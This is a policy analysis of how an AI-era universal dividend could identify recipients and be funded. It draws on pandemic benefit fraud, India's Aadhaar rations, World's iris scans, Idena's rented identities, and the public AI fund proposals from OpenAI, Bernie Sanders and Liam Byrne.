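Moving from the middle limit to the stricter one would save $150 million but withhold another $2.7 billion from people entitled to it. The $300 million in false payments would cost each honest recipient about a dollar if everyone shared the loss, while each person wrongly refused loses $1,000.

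The looser limit is less attractive than that suggests, because the number of false claims isn't fixed. Account farmers file more when claims are cheap to make and some succeed. If thieves could file a billion false claims by computer, the scheme would pay 10 million of those claims even at the middle limit.

### Jobless benefits and stimulus payments

American states paid roughly $900 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic. *Unemployment Insurance*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates that $100 billion to $135 billion of this, or 11% to 15%, was lost to fraud between April 2020 and May 2023. By May 2023 the states had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, about 1% of the lower estimate.

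The auditors checked a sample of payments and used a statistical model to estimate fraud in the rest. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Department of Labor replied that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", but didn't dispute that fraud was rampant early on. In an earlier report, GAO applied the low end of the department's fraud rate for regular benefits and estimated over $60 billion in fraud, which would still be about 7% of the money paid out.

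The US Government Accountability Office blamed the fraud on the huge demand for benefits and the need to set up new programmes quickly. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was the most exposed programme. Congress created it in March 2020 for self-employed people, gig workers and others whom the regular system didn't cover. Applicants only had to state that the pandemic had put them out of work. Congress didn't require proof of earlier employment until December 2020, so for nine months anyone with a stolen name and Social Security number could make a plausible claim.

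States also failed to compare their lists of claimants. The Labor Department's inspector general later identified about $29 billion in potentially fraudulent payments to Social Security numbers used to claim in more than one state. A shared national list could have caught many of these before payment, without asking honest applicants for anything more.

The government sent stimulus payments in the same months with far less fraud of this kind. The Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency, already had most people's names, Social Security numbers, incomes, and bank accounts or addresses, so it calculated and sent their payments without an application. This left thieves with much less to forge. People stole some payments, for example by filing false tax returns, but there is no sign that losses came near 11%.

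The mistakes with the first US stimulus payment mostly came from the government's records. By the end of April 2020, the government had sent nearly 1.1 million payments, worth about $1.4 billion, to people who had died. It had also missed many people who earned too little to file a tax return. That September, the IRS wrote to about nine million people who might be entitled to a payment and hadn't claimed it. Some of them probably didn't qualify, but it's still likely that many more living people missed the payment than dead people were sent one.

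Jobless benefits are harder to check than a universal dividend would be, because last year's tax return can't show who lost a job last week. A government could use existing records to pay most people the dividend automatically, as it did with the stimulus, and have its staff focus on finding people missing from those records.

### Faces and voices that AI can copy

The pandemic thieves relied mainly on stolen personal details. Many states responded by asking claimants for a photograph of an identity document and a video selfie. AI has since weakened that defence because it can produce a convincing moving face from a few photographs. It can also copy a voice from a short recording.

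In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The State Department said the attempts failed and weren't very sophisticated. They required little access to Rubio, because his speeches are widely available online. Most people now have enough photographs and video online for a thief to try to impersonate them too.

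That July, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some banks still accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity, and that AI had already defeated this check. He was right about voices, although he gains if people believe him because he also co-founded World, which sells a way to prove that someone is human.

Businesses have started to pay for protection against bots and deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of people. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that Zoom planned to use World's system against deepfakes on video calls, and that DocuSign was testing it for digital signatures. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Bain Capital and the investment firm VanEck were also adopting it by October, and that bots have caused billions of dollars of fraud. These purchases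 show that firms are worried, but they are poor evidence of how much of the fraud comes from fake faces and voices.

Payment schemes are most vulnerable to faked faces where people enrol from home. A thief who wanted 10,000 payments once had to find 10,000 accomplices for the video checks or avoid the checks, but can now try to generate the faces. Requiring people to appear in person would stop this, but it would be hard on those who are ill, disabled or a day's journey from an office. The scheme could limit the burden by requiring only one visit, or by requiring visits only from people whose records don't match.

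### Fingerprints for food in India

India has checked people in person on a far larger scale than anyone else. Its identity system, Aadhaar, gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began requiring a fingerprint from people collecting subsidised grain at ration shops. The state hoped to stop dealers from recording sales to people who had never come to the shop, then selling those people's grain elsewhere.

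In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied this change with the state's help. They randomly assigned 132 sub-districts, in an area with about 15 million ration recipients, to get the fingerprint machines early or late. They then surveyed households, and the difference between the grain the state had sent out and the grain households reported receiving was mostly theft.

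The fingerprint rule didn't reduce theft at first. A fingerprint proves that someone came to the shop, but not how much rice they took home. A dealer could scan the fingerprint of a woman entitled to 25 kilos, give her 22 and record 25. Meanwhile, households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits.

Theft fell only when the state started using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. If a shop received 1,000 kilos and recorded sales of 800, the state assumed that 200 were left and sent that much less the next month. Dealers who had already sold the 200 on the side were now short. Some passed the shortage on to customers, so between a fifth and a third of the reduction came out of the grain households received.

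Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand after her family lost a ration card that wasn't linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said the girl had starved, but officials blamed malaria.

The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors think even this account is too favourable to the reforms. They call the fingerprint rule "pain without gain" and point out that the policy of sending less grain, which produced the fall in theft, didn't last long. They are right that the rule achieved little on its own, but the records it produced made the later policy possible. According to Scroll.in, Drèze also calculated that cardholders in Ranchi district, which includes the state capital, received only 49% of their entitlement in a single month after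 fingerprints became compulsory. That figure has no comparison group, so ordinary theft could account for part of the shortfall.

An earlier trial by Muralidharan and colleagues went much better. To pay pensions and public works wages, the state of Andhra Pradesh gave people smartcards that stored their fingerprints.

| | Andhra Pradesh smartcards | Jharkhand ration shops |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 157 sub-districts, 19 million people | 132 sub-districts, 15 million people |
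| Without the new ID | People could still collect their money | Households lost about 10% of benefits |
| Theft | Fell by about 40% in the works programme | Fell only after the state sent less grain |
| Access | No measurable loss | 1.5 to 2 million people lost benefits at some point |

Andhra Pradesh kept paying people the old way if they had no card. After two years, only about half of payments in the smartcard areas used the new system. Thieves could still exploit the old system, but a broken machine or a missing card didn't cost a labourer a week's wages. The state also moved payments from post offices to local agents working for banks, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to fingerprint checks.

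The two states also had different goals. Andhra Pradesh wanted to get payments to people faster, and much of the money saved from theft went to the workers. Jharkhand wanted to spend less, so its officials had less reason to notice when a saving came from cutting off a hungry family rather than stopping a dishonest dealer. After a decade of this research, Muralidharan and colleagues put safeguards against exclusion first among their recommendations.

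How often people have to pass the check matters too. A ration shop checks them every month. If 1% of honest people failed each time by pure chance, the share missing at least one payment in a year would be:

1 − 0.99^12 = 11%

In practice, the same people tend to fail fingerprint checks repeatedly, because manual labour wears down fingerprints and old people's skin scans poorly. Fewer than 11% would miss a payment, but some people would miss many. A dividend scheme could avoid most of these missed payments by checking fingerprints once at enrolment and then paying into a bank account.

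### World's iris scan

World, which launched in 2023 as Worldcoin, aims to verify that each user is one real person, as Aadhaar does in India, but worldwide. It gives people tokens for joining, and its founders have presented it as a possible way to pay a global basic income. Its main contractor is Tools for Humanity, the company Altman started with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern.

A new user looks into the Orb, a camera about the size of a football. According to World's own description, reproduced in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs the face and eyes to confirm that a live person is there, and turns the pattern of each iris into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros. World says the Orb then encrypts the pictures, sends them to the user's phone and deletes its own copy.

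World compares the new code with the codes of everyone who has already joined. Two pictures of the same eye never give the same code, because light and angle vary, but they usually differ in a small share of the digits. Codes from different people differ in nearly half. World has to choose how many digits can differ before it treats two codes as coming from different people. If the limit is too low, someone could enrol twice because of a bad photograph, and if it is too high, World will mistake a newcomer for an existing user and turn them away.

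The second mistake becomes more common as the system grows, since each newcomer's code has more chances to match someone else's:

chance of a wrongful match ≈ people enrolled × error rate of one comparison

Suppose one comparison in a trillion falsely matches two different people. With 18 million people enrolled, about one newcomer in 55,000 would be mistaken for someone already enrolled and refused. With 8.3 billion enrolled, the chance would be about one in 120. The last people to join would face most of these refusals, and in a worldwide scheme they would probably be the poorest and most remote. They would need a second test and a person to appeal to.

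Fintech News Singapore reported in July 2026 that more than 39 million people had joined World and that over 18 million of them had been scanned by an Orb. Only the Orb count is evidence of how many unique people have joined. It is about 0.2% of the world's population and had barely grown since April, when Axios reported 17.9 million, including about 1.1 million in North America.

World's payments are small and unsteady. At the 2023 launch, a new user could claim 25 tokens, worth about $50. Biometric Update's *World raises $65M in token liquidation to fund more biometric Orbs* reports that the World Foundation sold tokens in 2026 at an average of 27 cents. At that price, 25 tokens would be worth less than $7. World has since changed the size of its grants, but they still don't resemble an income.

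### Paying people for their scans

Several governments object to World paying people to register. Privacy law in many countries lets a company collect biometric data only if people freely agree, and a regulator may doubt that a poor person who needs the money is free to refuse. Brazil ordered the company to stop offering cryptocurrency for registrations, starting on 25 January 2025, according to ID Tech's *Brazil Bans World ID Crypto Program*.

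The Philippines went further that October and told Tools for Humanity to stop processing personal data from its app and Orbs. The country's privacy commission held that paying for scans was undue influence and that the company collected more data than it needed (GMA News, *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns*). *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection* (Ronda, 2025) quotes an official who put the reward at 2,000 pesos (about $35) to $100, offered at 31 locations.

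The company said it would ask the commission to reconsider. It told the Daily Tribune (2025) that it had spent a year meeting the country's requirements, and that the order could deny millions of Filipinos protection from scams and AI-driven fraud. A local operator said that it doesn't store, sell or buy biometric data.

If regulators generally took the Philippine view, no private company could run a dividend this way, because people would be scanned in order to get money, and the offer would always influence their decision. A government could instead require a check by law, as India did, but it would then have to provide another way to collect the money for people who refused or couldn't use the machine.

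European regulators have worried more about what happens to the iris codes. In December 2024 the data protection authority in Bavaria, where World has its European headquarters, concluded that the process carried "fundamental data protection risks for a large number of data subjects" (Euronews, 2024). The decision, BayLDA (2025), orders World to erase any iris codes collected from July 2023 to December 2024 that it still stores and compares with those of new users.

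Tools for Humanity's chief privacy officer told Biometric Update that the ruling concerned an old process. World used to keep the codes in a database, but it now splits each one into three encrypted pieces and stores them separately so that no single holder can read the code. Whether this counts as deletion is partly a legal question, because World still has to use the pieces to check whether a newcomer has already enrolled.

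Any scheme of this type can recognise people who have already claimed only if it keeps some information about them, which makes it difficult to delete their records completely. In November 2025, Thailand ordered World to delete more than 1.2 million iris records, according to DL News. If World erased every trace of those records, it could not tell if the same people signed up again.

World has had trouble returning to places that stopped it. Spain suspended its scans in March 2024. When the company planned to reopen in Barcelona in February 2026, the Spanish regulator warned that it might break European law. PPC Land stresses that the warning was not a finding against the company, but it was enough to delay the opening, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026). A worldwide dividend that relied on one company's cameras would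 leave out everyone in a country that banned them.

### Proving personhood without giving a name

A team from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations has proposed a more general approach that doesn't depend on iris scans. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital certificate that lets people show a website they are human without revealing who they are. A government, a bank or a company like World could issue it after checking a passport or meeting the person. World's ID is one version of this.

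The proposal has two requirements. An issuer may give each person only one credential, and nobody should be able to follow a person from one website to another, even if the issuer and the websites share their data. These seem to conflict, but cryptography can satisfy both. Each credential contains a secret, and the phone combines it with the name of the website:

pseudonym = scrambled(secret, website)

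The scrambling is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A person gets the same pseudonym each time they visit a payment site, so the site can refuse a second claim. They get a different pseudonym on a dating site, and nobody can link the two. The phone also supplies a mathematical proof that the secret belongs to a valid credential, without revealing which one.

Adler and colleagues wanted mainly to protect websites from floods of AI-run accounts. They assume that AI can't turn up in person at an office or break the strongest encryption. Websites can tolerate someone getting one credential from a government and another from a bank, because three or four accounts per person are only a nuisance. With a dividend, however, every extra credential would bring an extra payment, so the scheme would have to accept only one issuer or make the issuers compare their lists.

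Whoever runs a dividend also needs facts that an anonymous credential hides, because they have to stop paying people who die or move away, collect any tax due and decide whether a child's money goes to a parent. Credentials that expire every year would stop most payments to people who have died, but everyone would have to renew them and some would miss the deadline. A national scheme probably gains little from hiding names, since the tax office already knows them. Anonymity is more useful for payments across borders, because a refugee may have good reason to stay off a government's list.

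### Accounts for sale

Paying real people for their accounts is simpler than fooling a uniqueness check, and even a perfect check would not prevent it. In August 2024 police in Singapore arrested five people over a trade in World accounts. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement In Providing Payment* (2024) alleges that three of them recruited people to sign up, then paid them cash for their accounts and tokens. Some of the accounts went to two suspected buyers, and officers seized more than 200 phones.

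Singapore had no specific offence for buying and selling Worldcoin accounts. The police investigated the five for providing payment services without a licence, and by September they were investigating seven people, according to The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024). The cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT has since claimed that verified accounts are traded on a black market, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of its size.

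World lets people recover an account by scanning again at an Orb. This makes accounts risky to buy, because the seller could take the money and then reclaim the account. In a blog post quoted by The Block, World admitted that such precautions don't "entirely safeguard against collusion".

An obvious way around rules against selling accounts is to rent them instead. Suppose an account brings in $20 a month and its owner can reclaim it at any time. A buyer would be foolish to pay $200 upfront but could safely pay $5 a month. The monthly payments give the owner a reason not to reclaim the account, and if the owner does, the buyer loses at most $5. Renting becomes more attractive as the rules against selling become more effective.

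### Idena's hired humans

The best evidence on rented identities comes from Idena, a small blockchain that launched in August 2019 and promised every person one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces its history up to May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens, so their unflattering findings are more believable.

Idena used timed puzzles instead of biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all users had to log in at the same moment and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed the same photographs in two different orders, only one of which made a sensible story. Software at the time couldn't solve these reliably, and few people could finish two sets in the time allowed, so hardly anyone could run more than one account. AI has since improved so much that the puzzles would probably give far less protection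 today.

Idena's designers also tried to make accounts hard to sell. The system locked away 20% of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw this money, but doing so cancelled the account. A seller who had kept a copy of the key could therefore take the savings and leave the buyer with nothing. By the standards of most identity systems, Idena was a technical success because it kept out bots, checked that people were real and made accounts hard to trade.

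Yet within 18 months, groups of accounts were sending their rewards to the same address at the same time. Operators, whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call "puppeteers", had hired people to solve the puzzles and kept control of the keys themselves. One operator admitted to having more than 500 people, and another, in Indonesia, had over 1,400 paid accounts. Some used altered versions of Idena's software that hid the keys from the workers.

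The profits were large compared with local wages. The median reward was $14 per account for up to half an hour's work, including preparation, while the median hourly wage was about $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. If the Indonesian operator earned the median reward on 1,400 accounts, the total was $19,600 a round. Paying the local median wage for half an hour's work on each account would have cost about $500.

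By May 2022 control of the network looked like this:

| | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 3 operators | About 19% | About 24% |
| Largest 23 operators | At least 40% | About 48% |

The 23 made up less than 0.6% of the separate people and groups on the network. The public record alone would have shown thousands of real, unique people, each receiving a reward.

Some participants didn't consider themselves victims. To earn full rewards alone, a user had to keep a computer running, maintain a good connection, update software and exchange tokens for local money. Operators did all of this, and some workers returned to them after learning how the system worked. Family groups may have shared the money fairly. Ohlhaver and colleagues couldn't distinguish these groups from exploitative ones using the transactions, because operators paid their workers separately, in cash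 or local currency. They also found a photograph from one operator of children solving the puzzles.

People would be less willing to give up a dividend of $1,000 a month than one of $14 a fortnight, and they would find out sooner what the larger payment was worth. But operators would also gain more from pressuring them. An employer, landlord or violent partner could demand the money without touching the account. No iris scan or puzzle can detect this, because the person who passes the check is who they claim to be.

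World takes less of a person's time than Idena did, because an Orb scan happens only once. DL News reports that World is also building a tool that lets verified people give their credentials to AI agents, which can then shop or book meetings for them. The tool would also let an operator who had collected a thousand people's accounts run them all by computer, without hiring the people again. Websites can request a fresh face check on the account owner's phone, but an operator could pay the owner for the few seconds this takes.

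A payment scheme has some defences that Idena lacked. It can pay into a bank account in the person's own name, tell people in plain terms how much they should receive, and let them change the account by visiting an office, without the operator's help. Officials can also look for hundreds of people sharing one account or phone. But they would have to speak to those people before stopping the payments, because the same pattern could come from a care home or a village with one working phone.

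## Plans for a public fund that owns AI company shares

A direct-payment scheme needs a source of money as well as a way to identify every claimant. In 2026, OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and the British MP Liam Byrne each proposed a public fund that would share in the growth of AI. All three are still proposals.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5% offer

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a policy document in April 2026. According to the main passage, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in growth from AI. It could hold "diversified, long-term assets", meaning shares in AI companies and in many other firms that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". OpenAI left it to politicians and AI companies to decide where the first assets would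 come from.

That passage gives no size for the fund and no payout rule. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to develop them.

OpenAI has been more specific in private. It spent more than a year discussing a donation of 1% to 5% of its shares with White House officials, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The talks were still at an early stage in July, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% as well, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026).

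In June President Donald Trump said that a public stake would be "a beautiful thing" and would make Americans partners in AI (Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026)). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that his administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel (cited in Gioino's *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (2026)). In 2025 Trump ordered officials to set up a sovereign wealth fund, but Cato's Tad DeHaven points out that an executive order can't create one. The White House had published no details of any AI stakes by July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

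A 5% stake would pay for very little. For every $1 trillion that a company is worth, the government would get shares worth $50 billion. A 5% yearly payout on those shares would be $2.5 billion, or about $7 for each US resident.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders wants a share ten times as large. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, large AI models or advanced robots.

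Each company would pay the levy in new shares. In an example from *An End to AI Competition?*, by the conservative think tank American Action Forum, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, which would then own half the company. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as large a stake. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the levy would apply only to those operations.

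Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the government would also get a matching number of shares whenever a company issued more, even to pay its staff.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

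### Byrne's plan for Britain

*A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of a company's gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help produce them. Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, would build it out of Britain's existing Sovereign AI Fund. The plan is his own and not government policy.

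Byrne's first example of public help is electricity. In July, Britain's energy regulator said that 315 data-centre projects had applied to join the grid, although some may be speculative or duplicates. Byrne says companies such as Microsoft are being offered connection dates as late as 2033. A company might well give up some shares for a grid connection several years earlier.

This is closer to Norway's oil licences than to Sanders's levy, because the state would be trading something it controls. It also creates its own risk of capture, since officials could favour a data centre that offered them shares over a factory that could not.

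Byrne also hopes that a dividend would make people more willing to accept AI. He cites a King's College London poll in which 65% of the public expected the benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected fair sharing. But the existing fund is only £500 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, or about £7 per Briton. A fund that paid out 5% a year would need nearly £1.4 trillion to give everyone £1,000 annually.

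### From $7 trillion to $1,000 each

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the American fund would start with $7 trillion. Since it would own half of each business, the businesses must be worth about $14 trillion in total. The payment would be:

0.05 × $7 trillion / 340 million residents = $1,029 each

This assumes the levy wouldn't lower share prices. If investors valued the businesses 30% less because the government had half the votes, the fund would start at $4.9 trillion and pay $721.

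Share prices could also fall for other reasons. The Congressional Research Service notes that US shares were expensive by historical standards in August 2026, and that past investment booms in canals, railways and the internet often ended badly. The Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology shares, fell by more than three quarters after its peak in 2000. A 60% fall in AI shares is therefore a reasonable test of such a fund.

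The bill bases each payment on the average of the fund's month-end values over one financial year. The table compares that rule with a five-year average, assuming the shares fall 60% at the start of the first year and don't recover.

| | One-year average, as in the bill | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $1,029 | $1,029 |
| Year 1 | $412 | $906 |
| Year 2 | $412 | $782 |
| Year 3 | $412 | $659 |
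| Year 4 | $412 | $535 |
| Year 5 | $412 | $412 |

A family of four would go from about $4,100 a year to $1,650 almost at once. The one-year average also covers the same year as the payment, so nobody would know the correct amount until that year was over. Alaska avoids this problem by leaving the most recent year out of its average.

If AI companies lost value, their shareholders would bear the loss, and the fund would own half the shares. It would lose $4.2 trillion, and each recipient would lose about $620 a year. Sanders's office says the companies "would bear the losses, not the federal government". That is true only in the sense that the government wouldn't have bought the shares or borrowed to get them, unlike Malaysia's 1MDB, which borrowed for its investments.

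### Where the cash would come from

A fund worth $7 trillion can still have almost no cash. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would come from company dividends, Sanders told reporters. He acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit.

OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to internal documents cited by Fortune (2026). Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from its operations in 2025, twice its revenue. Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter. Large chipmakers and cloud companies earn far more, but the cloud companies in particular are spending heavily on data centres.

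If the companies in the fund paid dividends worth 0.5% of their value each year, the fund would receive $35 billion, enough for $103 per person. To provide the full $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get the other half. That is more than the AI investment expected in the United States in 2026, which the Congressional Research Service puts at close to $600 billion.

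With half the votes, the commission could press AI companies to pay more, as Mongolia's government can with its mining companies. The AI companies would then have less to invest in the growth that later payments depend on. Congress could instead cover the missing $315 billion through taxes or borrowing, but then most of the "AI dividend" would not come from AI profits.

The fund would work better if it could sell a small part of its holdings each year. If its shares rose in value by more than 5% a year, it could sell enough to make the full payment and still grow. But sales of up to $350 billion a year might push prices down, and the public would gradually give up the votes that Sanders wants it to have.

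### One industry or many

OpenAI's fund would be much less exposed to an AI crash because it would also own other companies. If a quarter of its money were in AI shares, and a crash cut those by 60% and everything else by 20%, the fund would lose 30%. If it had started at $7 trillion with a 5% payout, payments would fall to $721, compared with $412 from an AI-only fund. The 30% loss is slightly less than the 35% that the managers of Norway's diversified fund estimated for their own AI crash scenario.

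Diversification also reduces the gains. If AI shares tripled and all others rose by half, the AI-only fund would pay $3,088 per person and the diversified one $1,930. The best argument for concentrating on AI is that this might happen when people had lost their jobs to AI and needed the money most.

On balance, the diversified fund looks better for a payment that people rely on when they budget. It would also share in the profits of ordinary firms that use AI to cut costs, which Sanders's levy would miss. A fund given a 5% stake could diversify fairly easily by selling part of it, but one that owned half the industry would struggle to sell its shares without driving down the price.

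### Owning the companies and regulating them

A government that owns AI shares has a financial reason to treat AI companies leniently. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes DeHaven, who says of the federal government, "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." He doubts that it could remain neutral as an owner too. If a regulator delayed a dangerous model and AI shares fell by 10%, the payment from Sanders's fund would drop by $103 per person, and AI companies would publicize the loss to voters.

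Oil states already tax, own and regulate the same companies. Norway taxes its oil companies heavily, controls the largest one and decides who may drill, yet nobody has looted its fund. The United States already has a stake in AI profits because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. Owning 5% of a company would raise the government's share of each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25 cents, and owning 50% would raise it to about 60 cents.

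The oil comparison shows that a government can manage the conflict of interest, though a state that pays for its schools with oil money still has a reason to approve more drilling. A larger stake would increase the conflict, but 5% adds little to what taxes already create.

AI companies may want the government to have a financial interest in them. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Fortune similarly calls a public stake a bailout for companies that lose tens of billions of dollars. Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund's money to rescue AI companies. Congress could still rescue them with other money, and would have more reason to if every voter's payment depended on the companies.

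Sanders is more worried that nobody can stop the companies. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", and that Altman's idea doesn't provide it. Non-voting shares would make political interference much harder, but voting power is a large part of what Sanders wants. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he said Altman "was not enthusiastic" about the plan when they met.

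Sanders's commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. It would use its votes to elect as many of each company's directors as it could. These directors could put those goals first "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. This makes it less likely that the government would ignore dangers for profit. But Sanders promises payments as well as these protections, and each decision that put safety or jobs ahead of profit could reduce the payments.

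The fund would receive half of every class of shares, so founders couldn't keep control through shares with extra votes. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but not force one through alone. If a company bought back shares from its private owners, the fund would have a majority.

The bill has protections against capture. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months. Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies. They also couldn't have worked for one in the previous two years or join one for five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. These rules are far stricter than those at 1MDB, where the prime minister had the final say.

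The appointment process is a weaker part of the plan. The president would choose four commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. Minority party leaders would supply no lists, though senior minority members of congressional committees would have a say on five seats. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, but a party that held the presidency and both chambers could still give itself a majority and fill the other seats with the candidates least likely to oppose it.

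The commission also wouldn't be allowed to use its votes to coordinate competing companies. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule, because the government's directors at every company would be pursuing the same goals. It also fears that firms would compete for the White House's favour instead of making better products. Norway's fund mostly avoids these problems because it holds small stakes and invests only for profit.

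A smaller provision would also tempt politicians. The Treasury secretary, who answers to the president, would estimate the value of any shares without a market price. A high estimate in an election year would allow larger payments.

### Who approves the payment and who receives it

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would not guarantee an annual dividend. Sanders's office says the bill would guarantee that AI's economic benefits improve everyone's lives, and its summary describes an annual dividend of 5%. But the bill only says that the money is "authorized to be appropriated". An authorisation permits spending but doesn't provide the money, so Congress would still have to pass an appropriation, and it could approve less than 5% or nothing.

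Congress could also spend the whole amount on housing and send nobody a payment, because the bill allows either use. Alaska's legislature has cut its dividend every year since courts confirmed that it needed an appropriation, and Congress would face the same temptation with a much larger sum. To prevent this, Sanders could write a permanent appropriation into the bill and reserve a fixed share for individuals. Social Security pensions already have a permanent appropriation, so they go out without a yearly vote. A later Congress could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

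OpenAI's proposal is even weaker on this point because it says only that returns "could" go to citizens. A donated stake held by the Treasury would not pay anyone unless Congress created a payment.

The plans are also vague about who would be paid. OpenAI refers to every citizen. Sanders's bill mentions both "the American people" and every person in the United States, so it could cover citizens or residents. If Congress excluded 20 million non-citizens, each remaining person's payment would rise by $65, from $1,029 to $1,094.

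The bill does not specify a register. Tax records are the obvious starting point, but they left out many people on low incomes during the pandemic. Officials could combine them with Social Security records, which cover most children and record deaths. They would still need offices where people missing from both lists could apply.

This would be harder in Britain because it has no population register. National Insurance numbers cover workers and benefit claimants but not most children, so Byrne's fund would probably also need health or child benefit records.

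### Objections to the levy

The first objection to Sanders's plan is that it may be illegal. The American Action Forum says in *The Daily Dish* that the levy would most likely be an illegal taking of private property, which the US Constitution forbids without fair compensation. The Congressional Research Service says companies or shareholders might challenge it in court.

Taxes don't normally count as takings, and the bill describes the levy as an excise tax on AI activity. A court would have to decide whether a charge that gives the government half the votes in selected companies counts as a tax. If it is a tax on owning property rather than on an activity, the Constitution may also require the government to divide the tax burden among the states by population, which would be unworkable here.

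Sanders argues that the public is owed a share because AI companies built their models from its books, art, code and conversations without permission or payment. This is a good reason to think the public deserves something, but it doesn't explain why the share should be half. The argument is also weaker for chipmakers, which didn't use the public's work to make their chips. A voluntary gift like OpenAI's avoids the legal problem, but the company decides how much to give.

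The levy could also discourage investment, especially through its rule on new shares. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half owned by the fund, raises $20 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $220 billion, and the fund's half is worth $110 billion. The new investors hold $20 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $90 billion, down from $100 billion. They would therefore prefer to borrow or not expand.

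Start-ups would also face a sharp threshold. A company whose AI receipts grew from $199 million to $201 million would have to give up a 50% stake. Splitting the company in two wouldn't avoid this, because the bill counts businesses under common control together. A levy that began at a few per cent and rose with company size would do less damage.

Some companies would try to leave the United States. The bill would still treat a company that moved abroad as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers ran it mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income remained there. It exempts companies that do substantial business in their new country, and some might manage to use this exemption. The rules also wouldn't stop founders from starting their next company in Paris or Singapore, where the US government would have trouble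 collecting half the shares.

### Public support

A June 2026 Verasight survey of 1,690 US adults found that 69% favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies*. Support was still 64% when Verasight told people that Sanders backed the proposal, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026).

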